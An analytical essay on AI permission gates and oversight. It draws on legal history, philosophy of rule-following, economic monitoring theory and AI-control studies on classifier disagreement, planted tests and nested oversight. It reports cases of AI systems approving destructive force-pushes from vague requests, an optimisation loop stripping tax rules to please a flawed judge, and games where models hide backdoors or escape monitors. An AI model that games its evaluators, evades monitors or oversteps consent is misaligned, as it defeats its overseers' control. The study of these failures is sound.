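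Their result applies only partly to a gate. The ethical layer could choose the robot's action and impose it, so reversing one sign turned a helpful robot into an adversarial one. A gate can only allow or refuse what the actor proposes. Someone who reversed its decisions could block useful work and let forbidden actions through, but could not use the gate to make a well-behaved agent delete anything. Developers who want to limit the damage from capture therefore have a reason to let the interpreter veto actions but not command them.

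### The interrogation memoranda of 2002

The US Office of Legal Counsel, in the Justice Department, interprets the law for the President and the rest of the executive branch. It is separate from the agencies that act on its advice but belongs to the same branch. In April 2002, after the arrest of Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members, the CIA asked the office what the federal statute against torture prohibited. The statute is an open-textured rule that covers acts intended to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering".

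On 1 August 2002, Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed a memorandum that his deputy, John Yoo, had mostly drafted. They concluded that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain that accompanies serious injury, such as death or organ failure. They added that the statute might be unconstitutional when applied to interrogations under the President's wartime powers, and that interrogators who broke it might be able to plead necessity or self-defence. The same day, Bybee signed a second, classified memorandum on specific techniques.

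Someone leaked the first memorandum to the press in June 2004. Jack Goldsmith, then head of the office, withdrew it. That December his successor, Daniel Levin, issued a replacement that removed or corrected much of its analysis.

In the Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), the Justice Department's ethics investigators argued that the Office of Legal Counsel had bent under pressure. They wrote that the memorandum's flaws "consistently favored a permissive view" of the statute. The activist group World Can't Wait quotes their finding that the lawyers who wrote it "tailored their analysis to reach the result desired by the client". The Government Accountability Project (2010) told the Senate that the investigators had concluded that Yoo committed intentional professional misconduct by violating his duty of independent legal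 judgement. John Bellinger, a lawyer at the National Security Council, told the investigators that Yoo was under "pretty significant pressure", according to Common Dreams' *Bush/Cheney Pulled Torture Strings* (2010), an opinion piece. Patrick Philbin, another lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, recalled hearing at nine or ten at night that Bybee had to sign that night, according to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum.

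The office also had defenders. Yoo denied that anyone had pushed him in either direction. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that he and Bybee had done a lawyer's job, analysing the statute and leaving morality and policy to others. Michael Mukasey, Attorney General at the end of the Bush administration, and his deputy, Mark Filip, agreed that the memoranda contained errors but objected that the investigators had ignored how little time the lawyers had and the circumstances after the September 2001 attacks.

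In *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010), David Margolis, a senior career official in the department, then overruled the finding against both men. He held that the investigators had not identified a known and unambiguous standard that Yoo and Bybee had broken. He also criticised them for leaving their usual framework out of their first two drafts. He added that he was not endorsing the legal work.

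Bellinger and Yoo may both have been right. The Common Dreams piece argues that the White House first made sure the work went to a lawyer who already held extreme views on presidential power. A client that can choose the interpreter may get the reading it wants from a lawyer who sincerely believes it and feels no pressure. Developers can do the same with models. If a company tries several candidate gates and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints, it may end up with a permissive gate even though nobody influenced the gate's rulings.

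Replacing the reasoning didn't change the practical answer. In May 2005, the office concluded in new classified memoranda that the CIA's techniques would not violate the torture statute. A defender could say the original verdict was sound on narrower grounds. A critic could reply that the client still wanted the same answer, and World Can't Wait reports that the investigators mention "great pressure" from Vice President Dick Cheney over the 2005 memoranda. The record doesn't settle who is right, because an interpretation that pleases the client can still be correct.

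### Does the split reduce capture or concentrate it?

When an agent interprets its own rules, the interpreter already has an interest in the outcome, so no one needs to capture it. A gate adds an obstacle to self-interested interpretation, but many agents share it, so one bad change can affect them all. The interrogation memoranda spread in a similar way. Yoo wrote another memorandum for the Defense Department in March 2003, and the *Washington Post* reported that a Pentagon working group had used the 2002 reasoning.

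Suppose a company's agents propose 100 forbidden actions. Without a gate, all 100 run. A sound gate with a 17% miss rate lets 17 through, and a fully captured one lets all 100 through. If the gate is captured 5% of the time, an average of 0.95 × 17 + 0.05 × 100, or about 21, get through. The gate cuts the average number of forbidden actions that run by nearly four-fifths, but all 100 still run in the 5% of cases where it is captured.

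This calculation assumes that people behave the same way with a gate as without one, which is probably wrong because companies introduce gates so that agents can do more with less supervision. If the gate led people to give agents so much more freedom that the agents proposed about five times as many forbidden actions, the average harm would be the same as without a gate, and a period of capture would cause five times as much harm as having no gate.

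Goujon deliberately accepts this concentration. In his design, only the layer that validates actions can by itself broaden what the agents may do, as long as its inputs come from untampered components. This leaves fewer places to guard, and auditors know where to look, but it also makes that layer the obvious target for anyone who wants looser rules.

Concentrating interpretation in one gate is easier to accept when other safeguards still work after the gate fails. A server can block the deletion of protected branches no matter who requests it, and a backup on a machine the agent can't reach will survive a wrongful approval. Neither safeguard depends on how anyone interprets "clean up", so influencing the interpreter doesn't weaken them.

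## Who interprets the interpreter's own rules?

Claude Code's classifier works under a rule that a vague request does not authorise a destructive action. To apply it to "clean up old branches", the classifier has to decide whether the request is vague and whether the deletion is destructive. Anthropic could define both words, but the classifier would then have to interpret the definitions. This is the *regress of interpretation*, the worry that rules for reading rules need further rules for reading them. As an argument, it runs:

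1. To apply a rule to a case, one must first interpret the rule.
2. An interpretation is correct only if a further rule makes it correct.
3. One must apply that further rule too, and so interpret it.
4. Therefore the interpreting never ends, and no application of a rule is ever settled.

If the argument is sound, a separate interpreter only moves the problem to the interpreter's own rules. Anyone who thinks a correct interpretation always requires a further rule can hardly deny that the further rule must also be applied. The dispute is therefore about whether applying a rule always involves interpreting it, and whether only another rule can make an interpretation correct.

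### How philosophers and lawyers arrived at it

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant described judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. He argued that logic can't teach this ability by supplying rules for it, because using those rules would take judgement too. A doctor, judge or statesman may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them. Kant attributed this to a lack of natural talent or too little practice on examples and real cases. He used this regress to show that people need something besides rules, and he didn't doubt that people with good judgement apply them correctly.

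Lewis Carroll described a version of this regress for logical inference in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he won't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other without a further premise that if those statements are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles writes it down, and the Tortoise accepts it but still doesn't draw the conclusion. He asks for another premise connecting everything written so far to the conclusion, and because he does this each time, Achilles never finishes writing.

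The usual lesson is that a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and adding a premise can't replace that step. Suppose a classifier's prompt contains the rule "block unauthorised destructive actions", and the classifier has already judged a deletion to be unauthorised and destructive. A developer could add "when an action meets both conditions, output a block". But a classifier that needed this sentence to get from the rule to the verdict would need another sentence to apply that one.

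Courts interpret statutes using rules called canons of interpretation, such as the rule that words have their ordinary meaning. H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), pointed out that the canons are themselves general rules whose general terms need interpretation, so they can reduce uncertainty about a statute but can't eliminate it. Kasatkin (2019), in *Eliminability of “Open Texture” of Law*, defends this conclusion against Ronald Dworkin, who held that legal questions have right answers.

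Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule chose quiet over cars but never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars, so studying their intentions wouldn't reveal an answer. Whoever decides the case has to make that choice. The user who typed "clean up old branches" may likewise have had no view about the server.

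### Following a rule without interpreting it

Hart also thought that general terms seem to need no interpretation in familiar cases, because people agree on how to apply them. This conflicts with the claim that every application of a rule requires an interpretation. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) attacks that claim directly.

In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder shows an assistant a written sign, and the assistant looks it up in a table that pairs signs with pictures of building stones. He was trained to use the table, perhaps partly by running a finger across it from left to right. Someone could add a diagram of arrows to show how to read the table, and then more rules to explain the arrows. But the table wasn't incomplete without the arrows. Wittgenstein thought an explanation only has to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, "not every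 one that I can imagine". A signpost is adequate if it works in normal circumstances, even though a sufficiently odd traveller could follow it in the wrong direction.

Later in the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein traces the regress to the mistaken assumption that a rule can guide someone only through an interpretation. If that were so, any action could accord with the rule on one interpretation and conflict with it on another, so talk of following or breaking the rule would lose its sense. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that this passage undermines itself and so can't state a definite view of rule-following. Even if Lane is right, Wittgenstein's earlier remarks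 about explanations still count against the regress.

Some philosophers think the regress returns in another form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Paul Boghossian argues that following a rule involves accepting it and then inferring what it requires in a given case. Since inference is itself a form of rule-following, each act of following a rule would require another, much as in Carroll's story. Alexander Miller replies that no extra inference comes between accepting a rule and applying it, because a person can apply the rule through their training in a practice of following rules of that sort. Crispin Wright concludes that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us.

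Miller's reply is a reasonably good description of what a gate has to do. Auto mode's fast check outputs a single word, with no written reasoning between the rule and the verdict. The computation inside the model always ends, and it isn't another text that needs interpreting, though one could call it an interpretation. The regress therefore doesn't prevent a model from reaching a verdict, but the verdict may or may not be correct.

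### Kripke's sceptic

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt about whether any fact makes one application of a rule correct and another incorrect. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant a different function, "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the person should now answer 5 to use the word as before.

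Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The person might appeal to a general instruction they learned, such as how to count out two heaps together, but the sceptic can give its words a deviant reading too. The sceptic allows the person perfect memory and full access to their own mind, so the doubt isn't about how anyone could find out what they meant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the conclusion is that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what they mean by their words.

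Theories that identify meaning with dispositions have trouble counting mistakes as mistakes. A natural response is that people mean addition because they are disposed to give sums as answers, but they are also disposed to give some wrong answers. For example, in one of auto mode's misses, the classifier took "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. If the rule about consent meant whatever the classifier is disposed to do with it, that verdict would be correct by definition.

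Jared Warren has tried to solve this by counting only dispositions that show up in normal conditions and survive rechecking. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* reports two objections. Miller and Olivia Sultanescu doubt that anyone can specify normal conditions without already relying on facts about meaning. Andrea Guardo asks why the dispositions that leave out mistakes should determine what someone means, when the wider set that includes mistakes is just as real. Rechecking also wouldn't help with a classifier that makes the same misreading every time.

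Kripke found the sceptic's conclusion intolerable. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he offered a "sceptical solution" that gives up the search for a fact that determines what someone means. Instead, it says that a community accepts that someone means addition when the person's answers agree with its own often enough. Kripke endorsed neither the argument nor the solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* make clear. John McDowell rejects the problem because he thinks it mistakenly assumes that understanding an expression always involves interpreting it. But a critic of McDowell can still ask what makes some uses of a word correct, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

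Developers can leave that question open. If the sceptic is right, the user's request and the actor's system prompt have no determinate meaning either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one arrangement over another. Replacing the model with a fixed program doesn't help, since Kripke considered machines that embody a function and his sceptic rejects them too. Reiland also distinguishes the question of what guides a speaker from that of what gives a mental state its content. Developers can measure whether a gate's verdicts are correct without knowing whether anything guides the gate as a rule guides a person, but they need a standard of correctness that is independent of those verdicts.

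### What makes a reading correct, if not another rule?

That standard can come from the practice of the people who use the rule. A programmer who joins a team learns that "clean up the PR" means tidying the code and the description. The team corrects the programmer's mistakes until the programmer reads such requests as the others do. The team doesn't need a rule for interpreting "clean up" to tell that a newcomer who deleted half of the change misunderstood the request.

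Precedent adds a record of earlier decisions to practice, but a precedent also has to be interpreted. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy might wonder whether he must use the same hand, move as slowly or put the hat under the seat. He uses common sense and what he knows about adults' purposes to work out which features matter. In an unclear case, a court similarly has to decide whether the new facts resemble the old ones closely enough in the relevant respects, which the earlier decision doesn't settle, although the court's answer isn't arbitrary.

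In 1950, the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that adding canons doesn't remove the need for this judgement. He set 28 canons beside 28 opposing ones. Under one canon, a statute can't go beyond its text, but under the opposing canon, courts may carry it beyond its text to achieve its purpose. Another pair requires courts to give effect to every word, but lets them disregard words inserted by mistake or in conflict with the rest of the statute. Since each side can cite a canon, a lawyer has to win the argument by other means, and Llewellyn thought lawyers should rely mainly on the good sense of the situation.

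Antonin Scalia later objected that this made the canons look more contradictory than they are, because many of the supposed opposites only show that a canon has exceptions. He treated each canon as one indication of meaning, which stronger indications can outweigh. That is a fair defence, but the interpreter still has to weigh the indications, and would also have to apply any rule for weighing them.

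Trained judgement, practice and precedent show that a rule can sometimes be applied correctly without a further rule to interpret it. But they work only as far as the people or models applying the rule agree, and a language model hasn't worked on the team whose instructions it is reading. Wittgenstein says that a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes doesn't, and that this is an empirical matter. Researchers can measure whether a rule leaves room for doubt when language models apply it.

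### How far do model interpreters agree?

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave five open models a rule, a user's message and a chatbot's reply, and asked each whether the reply complied. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and took the conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then tested the five that caused the most disagreement on the full set of 5,000.

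For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of the rules, this happened in more than 85% of them. One of these rules requires a reply to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

A single dissenter among the five is enough for a conversation to count, so the models may be closer than these figures suggest. If each model independently gave the wrong answer 13% of the time, the chance of some disagreement would be:

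**1 − 0.87⁵ = 50%**

The 85% disagreement on the two worst rules is harder to excuse, since five people tossing coins would disagree only slightly more often, about 94% of the time. Still, these rules are sweeping aspirations, and the models applied them to ordinary chats. A rule against force-pushing would probably cause much less disagreement. The five models are also small and old by current standards, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the models that serve as gates today.

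He and colleagues then tested whether telling the models how to interpret the rules would help. They wrote twelve interpretive strategies, most adapted from the canons in a book by Scalia and Bryan Garner. "Narrow" means keeping to the ordinary meaning of the words, "Broad" means following the rule's purpose, and "Surplus Meaning" means assuming every word adds something. All five models received the same strategy at the same time.

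The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five rules they tested in full, average disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy, so giving them one generally reduced disagreement. But the models still didn't agree completely, as they would have if they had all applied a strategy in the same way. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from models that failed to follow the strategy or misread the conversation. The rest is what we would expect if, as Hart said, canons of interpretation themselves need interpretation.

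The benefit also varied from rule to rule. Most strategies worked well for a rule against making assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only Surplus Meaning had a positive "net effect", which is the average reduction in disagreement where the models had disagreed minus the average increase where they had agreed. A strategy with a negative score may still have reduced disagreement overall, because the score doesn't account for how many conversations are in each group. For example, if disagreement falls by 0.1 in 85% of conversations and rises by 0.3 in the other 15%, the score is −0.2, but average disagreement across all the conversations falls by 0.04.

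One result suggests that instructions may matter less than the model that interprets them. When He and colleagues gave a single model different strategies, its verdicts on the equality rule hardly changed, with a disagreement score of 0.029, the lowest in their list of stable rules. Yet the five models disagreed about the same rule in more than 85% of conversations, so most of that disagreement must have come from differences between the models. Kant would have predicted roughly the same of five judges with the same rulebook and different training. The researchers compared strategies on only one of the five models, so the result is suggestive at best.

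When given no strategy, all five models also sided with Broad on average where the Narrow and Broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, although most of them leaned toward Narrow on a few rules. A gate with the same habit would block more actions if it read "destructive" broadly, but approve more if it read the user's "clean up" broadly. A developer who simply tells a gate to interpret broadly may get both effects.

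Developers can also rewrite the rule instead of telling the model how to read it. He et al. used a small model to revise five rules until one judge gave nearly the same verdicts under all twelve strategies. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The new wording seems about as vague as the old to a human reader, and nobody tested whether different models would agree on it.

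Consistency can also come from changing what the rule requires. Another of their methods turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Overall, human annotators rejected this method's revisions for changing the rules' meaning too much. The researchers acknowledge that consistent verdicts may still depart from what the rule's writer intended. For example, a gate that blocked everything would be perfectly consistent, but it would also block actions the rule was meant to allow.

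### When more instructions do not fix the reading

Auto mode, a deployed system, has misread consent, as it did with "Clean up the PR". In other misses that Anthropic examined, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that one approval as permission for the new action. Like the boy with the hat, the classifier had to decide which features of the earlier approval mattered.

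The classifier had a rule for these cases, the strict rule about consent in its fixed template, but misapplied it. Anthropic tried to correct this through the prompt, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. The failure closely resembles that of Kant's judge, who knows the law but errs in applying it to a particular case.

A less philosophical explanation is that an instruction to be stricter about consent may make the classifier more suspicious of every request, so that it blocks more actions the user did authorise. If so, the attempts failed because they changed the threshold for blocking without helping the classifier tell real consent from apparent consent. Anthropic doesn't publish the instructions it tried or their effects, so it is unclear which explanation is right or whether a newer classifier would respond better. Anthropic could test this explanation by checking whether an added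 instruction changes verdicts only where consent is in doubt.

If more text doesn't help, developers have other ways to deal with an open-textured rule:

- They can train the interpreter on decided cases, which is how Kant thought judgement improves. The cases need to include some where a phrase like "clean up" did authorise the action, or the model may simply learn to refuse.
- They can replace the open-textured rule with a narrower one that leaves fewer cases undecided. Hart thought precise rules work best where one feature nearly always outweighs everything else, as with killing. Sending passwords to a stranger is a good candidate for this treatment, and deleting a branch is a poor one, because deleting branches is often harmless. If a rule fixes the answer too early, Hart warned, it settles "in the dark" cases that nobody has yet thought about.
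- They can have the system ask the user. A court usually can't ask a legislature what it meant, but a coding agent can ask whether "clean up" included the server. A reply such as "yes, delete those twelve branches from the server" removes the doubt that matters. Someone could still imagine a misunderstanding, but the classifier doesn't need to rule out every one of them.

### What a second reader adds

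An agent that interprets its own rules faces the same regress. It has to decide what "clean up" covers, and if its developer adds guidance on vague requests, it has to interpret that guidance too. With or without a separate interpreter, the series of texts is short and ends in a model's trained judgement. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer an agent that interprets its own rules, and such an agent also interprets them under pressure to finish the task.

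Separation adds an interpreter with its own instructions, which someone has to write and keep consistent with the actor's. When Anthropic changed auto mode's default policy to allow pushes to a project's main branch, an actor still instructed never to push there would have kept avoiding an action that the interpreter now permitted. If the actor's instructions instead allow something the interpreter forbids, the actor will keep proposing actions that are refused. The actor also has to interpret the refusals. If it learns only the name of the rule that matched, it has to work out which part of its plan triggered the rule.

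Two readers can also disagree about a rule after reading the same words. Such disagreement causes delay, but it can reveal that the rule is unclear. If an agent interprets its own rules and proceeds, nobody learns that another reader would have stopped it. A gate that refuses what the actor thought permissible leaves a record of the dispute, and developers can use these records to find the rules that most need rewriting. He et al. chose the examples for their revisions similarly, by looking for conversations on which differently instructed interpreters disagreed.

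The record is incomplete because it omits actions that an overcautious actor never proposes to the gate. It also omits cases that both models misread in the same way, which may be common when the models come from the same company. A model from another developer might expose more of these shared misreadings, since the five models in the study often interpreted the same rules differently. Which model is right is a question of authority that further interpretation will not settle.

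## Who checks the interpreter, and where does the checking stop?

Suppose a team's rule says that nobody may delete the branch called "main". The rule leaves almost nothing to interpret, but a gate could still approve the deletion because it overlooked part of a long command, because the agent's request swayed it, or because someone had tampered with its policy. Knowing what a rule means doesn't guarantee applying it faithfully, and a second regress threatens here:

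1. Whoever applies a rule may apply it carelessly or dishonestly.
2. Someone else must therefore check them.
3. The checker also applies a rule, about which verdicts to let stand.
4. So the checker needs a checker too, and the checking never ends.

This *regress of oversight* would remain even if every rule were perfectly clear. The argument assumes that each new checker needs as much checking as the last, and most replies to it reject that assumption.

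### Guards, owners and voters

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal's question with Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave an influential answer in 1972. When people work as a team, it is hard to tell who contributed what, so each has a reason to slack and the team needs a monitor. To stop the monitor from slacking, they proposed letting the monitor keep whatever the team earns beyond everyone else's wages. If the team earns 1,000 and the wages come to 800, the monitor keeps 200. If careless monitoring costs the team 50, the monitor loses the whole 50, so no one else needs to supervise the monitor.

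A language model can't keep a surplus, but the company that runs it can. If that company had to compensate people for branches its gate wrongly let an agent delete, and lost customers over false blocks, it would have a financial reason to check the gate properly. But it would also have a reason not to find the misses it would have to pay for, so someone other than the company would have to count them. David Rahman, another economist, makes a similar objection to Alchian and Demsetz, that a monitor who pays the workers out of the surplus gains by under-reporting what they did.

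Hurwicz lists several other ways for the series of guardians to end. Some enforcement is mechanical, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by conviction, and he thinks such people exist but are rare. Voters can dismiss the supervisors of corrupt officials, which gives the supervisors a reason to do their job. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle.

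The mechanical device carries over most easily, since a server can refuse to delete a protected branch whoever asks. Voting carries over badly because, although customers can abandon a coding agent whose gate they dislike, the colleague who loses a branch may not be a customer. Strulovici (2021) points out in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that the circle is vulnerable to collusion. He also proves that nobody in a straight chain monitors truthfully if monitors have no ethical motives, neighbours can bargain to hide what they find, and rewards are limited.

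Models don't bargain with money, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But it suggests that rewards alone won't keep a long chain of checkers honest, and that at least some of them have to be honest for other reasons. Developers can try to train a model to be the kind of honest official Hurwicz described, but they then need evidence that the training worked.

### Testing whether the monitor is watching

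*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows how to get such evidence without adding another monitor. The 2010 working paper of the same title begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

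On some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

The payments have to reflect how rare the tests are. In Rahman's main example, the owner tells a worker, Friday, to work on most days and secretly tells him to slack on the rest, and the monitor, Robinson, has to find out which days are which. Suppose slack days are 10% of the total and checking takes effort worth 1. The owner pays Robinson 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting slacking. If Robinson checks, he earns 2 on average and spends 1 in effort. If he always answers "he worked", he earns 1 on average and spends nothing. Both leave him with 1, so any larger payments in the same proportion make checking worthwhile. If slack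 days were only 1% of the total, the payment for correctly reporting one would have to be at least 100.

Training a gate raises the same problem, with scores in place of wages. If 1% of the training examples are forbidden actions and all examples count equally, a gate that approves everything scores 99%. It scores 50% if each forbidden example counts 99 times as much as a permitted one.

Planted actions can measure how well a gate works once it is in use, though they no longer serve as an incentive. Rahman's human precedents include American airport security, which projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, which mixes in images whose quality is already known. Anthropic similarly tested its paid testers by replacing one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Ann has to empty the till to run her test, and the owner loses a day of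 Friday's work by running his. A planted command causes very little disruption, because the harness can hold it back whatever the gate decides.

Under Ann's deal, Bob loses his wage for telling the truth if a waiter steals on a night when she took nothing. This doesn't arise in Rahman's model, because his contracts make the worker behave. The problem matters more for gates than for restaurants, because AI agents do sometimes attempt forbidden actions. Developers who treated every unplanted action as harmless would penalise the gate for correctly blocking the forbidden ones, so they should score only cases whose answer they know.

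The test also depends on secrecy. Rahman concedes that his contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. The actor therefore shouldn't know which requests are planted, and the planted requests need to look like ordinary work. Otherwise, a gate could learn to be careful only with the planted ones.

Rahman's reply to the regress depends on whether a monitor's shortcut would change the pattern of reports. The owner can discourage any shortcut that would sometimes change it. A shortcut that would never change it, whatever the worker does, catches misconduct just as well as proper monitoring, so nobody needs to detect it. The same is true of a gate that reaches its verdicts by an odd route, provided they would be equally good for every action an agent might propose. But developers can test only a sample of those actions, so they can't be sure that a gate meets this condition.

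### What a last word settles

At some point someone's verdict has to be final, or no action would ever run. H. L. A. Hart used the example of a game to discuss this in *The Concept of Law*. Players can apply the scoring rule themselves, but they may disagree, so the game gets an official scorer whose rulings are final. That finality can make it seem that the score is whatever the scorer says.

Hart thought this confused finality with infallibility. The scorer's ruling ends the dispute, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule as well as possible. A player who says the scorer got it wrong may be right, even though the ruling stands. If the only rule were the scorer's choice, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". The original game can continue despite some bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough, the players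 are no longer playing that game.

In the same way, a gate's refusal of a deletion settles what happens to the command, but it may still be a false block. Developers lose this distinction if they treat the gate's own verdicts as correct when they measure or retrain it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a system repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The agent reviewed contracts, and a second model judged its answers against stored labels. A software fault had labeled some contracts compliant when the human reviewer had found them noncompliant. The agent correctly reported that one of these contracts lacked required tax clauses, and the judge marked this as an error. The system then improved the agent's score by deleting the tax rules from its instructions. Nothing in the loop could use the contract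 policy to challenge a label, so the labels in effect determined what counted as correct, as the scorer's rulings do in a game of scorer's discretion.

### How many layers are worth adding?

The regress argument treats every missing checker as an equally serious gap, but the harm left to prevent shrinks with each one. Suppose that one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous and that each dangerous action does harm worth 10,000 minutes of work. The expected harm is then 10 minutes per action. Each layer of review takes 0.05 minutes per action and catches 80% of the dangerous actions that reach it, independently of the other layers. The *n*th layer saves:

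**10 × 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ⁻¹ minutes per action**

| Layer | Expected harm reaching it | Harm it prevents | Gain after its 0.05 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 7.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.013 | −0.037 |

The fourth layer is barely worth adding, and the fifth isn't. But this calculation ignores false blocks. Auto mode's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions. If each layer did the same and each false block wasted five minutes, a layer would take up 0.07 minutes per action, and the fourth would not be worth adding.

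This result depends mostly on the assumption that the layers fail independently. If later layers miss everything the first one misses, the second layer catches nothing new and its 0.05 minutes are wasted. Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose half of the dangerous actions that the first layer misses would get past every layer of the same kind. The second layer then saves 0.8 minutes and the third 0.16, but the fourth saves only 0.032 and isn't worth adding. One minute of expected harm per action remains, however many of these layers the developers add. A different kind of check that caught only a tenth of that remaining harm would save 0.1 minutes, twice the time it takes.

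A second model from the same company, running under similar instructions, may therefore add much less than its own catch rate suggests. Developers can test this by giving both layers the same planted actions and counting how many of the first layer's misses the second catches.

### Chains of models that vouch for one another

Each layer in that calculation can veto an action, so a dangerous action succeeds only if every layer misses it. In *nested oversight*, by contrast, a trusted weak model checks a stronger one, which, if it passes, becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. A single failure can make every later check unreliable, because they all depend on a model that shouldn't have passed.

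In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often such chains would succeed. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to provide oversight and the other tries to evade it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a working program and another audits it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer, and a third model narrates what happens. They then fitted lines relating skill at each role to a model's general ability. They measured both in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

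For a target model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best chain of overseers would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly above chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

Whether extra steps help depends on which role is easier. The table applies their formula to the same 400-point gap, assuming general ability improves performance in both roles equally.

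| Overseer's advantage over an equally able evader | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |

When the checker has no advantage, splitting the gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but not by enough to offset the extra chances to fail. With a 400-point advantage, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two. So a long chain of model checkers can't make up for evasion being easier than detection in a task.

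The success rates are extrapolations, since Engels and colleagues ran only single steps of oversight. They acknowledge that errors in a real chain may depend on one another. They also told the models to be deceptive, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to a human. The models are now old, so I put little weight on the exact percentages. The finding that success depends on who has the easier job comes from the formula and should hold for longer.

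Engels and colleagues also consider a chain that developers have to rebuild at regular intervals, where any failure is permanent. The overall risk of failure grows with each rebuild. If each chain had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that none had failed would drop below half by the seventh.

Most gates today don't need such a chain, because the reviewer can be about as capable as the actor. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models are better at both spotting risks and working out what the user wants. That is a reason to use a strong reviewer, but if we can't trust that reviewer, checking it becomes the harder task.

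### Where working designs stop

In many designs, the checking stops at a person. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that accountable humans have the final say on decisions, "which are rare", and that mechanical checks handle the many routine changes. In OpenAI's snapshot, however, the agent asked the user only after the reviewer had refused something. The user never saw the approved actions, so this kind of escalation can correct a mistaken refusal but can't reveal a mistaken approval.

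Auditors can check a random sample of approvals, but if one approval in 1,000 is wrong, they have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one mistake. Planting actions that the gate should block finds weaknesses much faster. If a gate misses 17% of them, 17 planted actions give a 96% chance of exposing at least one miss. Developers still need the random audit, because it can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. *The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that "an ungoverned governor fails silently", so it would also have companies measure how promptly people respond to escalations and whether they can override the system in a drill.

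In Wahi's design, a model called the Teacher grades each proposed change to an agent's instructions, but fixed programs make the final check. They can reject a change the Teacher approves, and the Teacher can't overrule them. Over about fifty rounds, these programs rejected or reversed 13 changes. The Teacher had read and approved six of these but failed to predict that they would make results worse. One cut the agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

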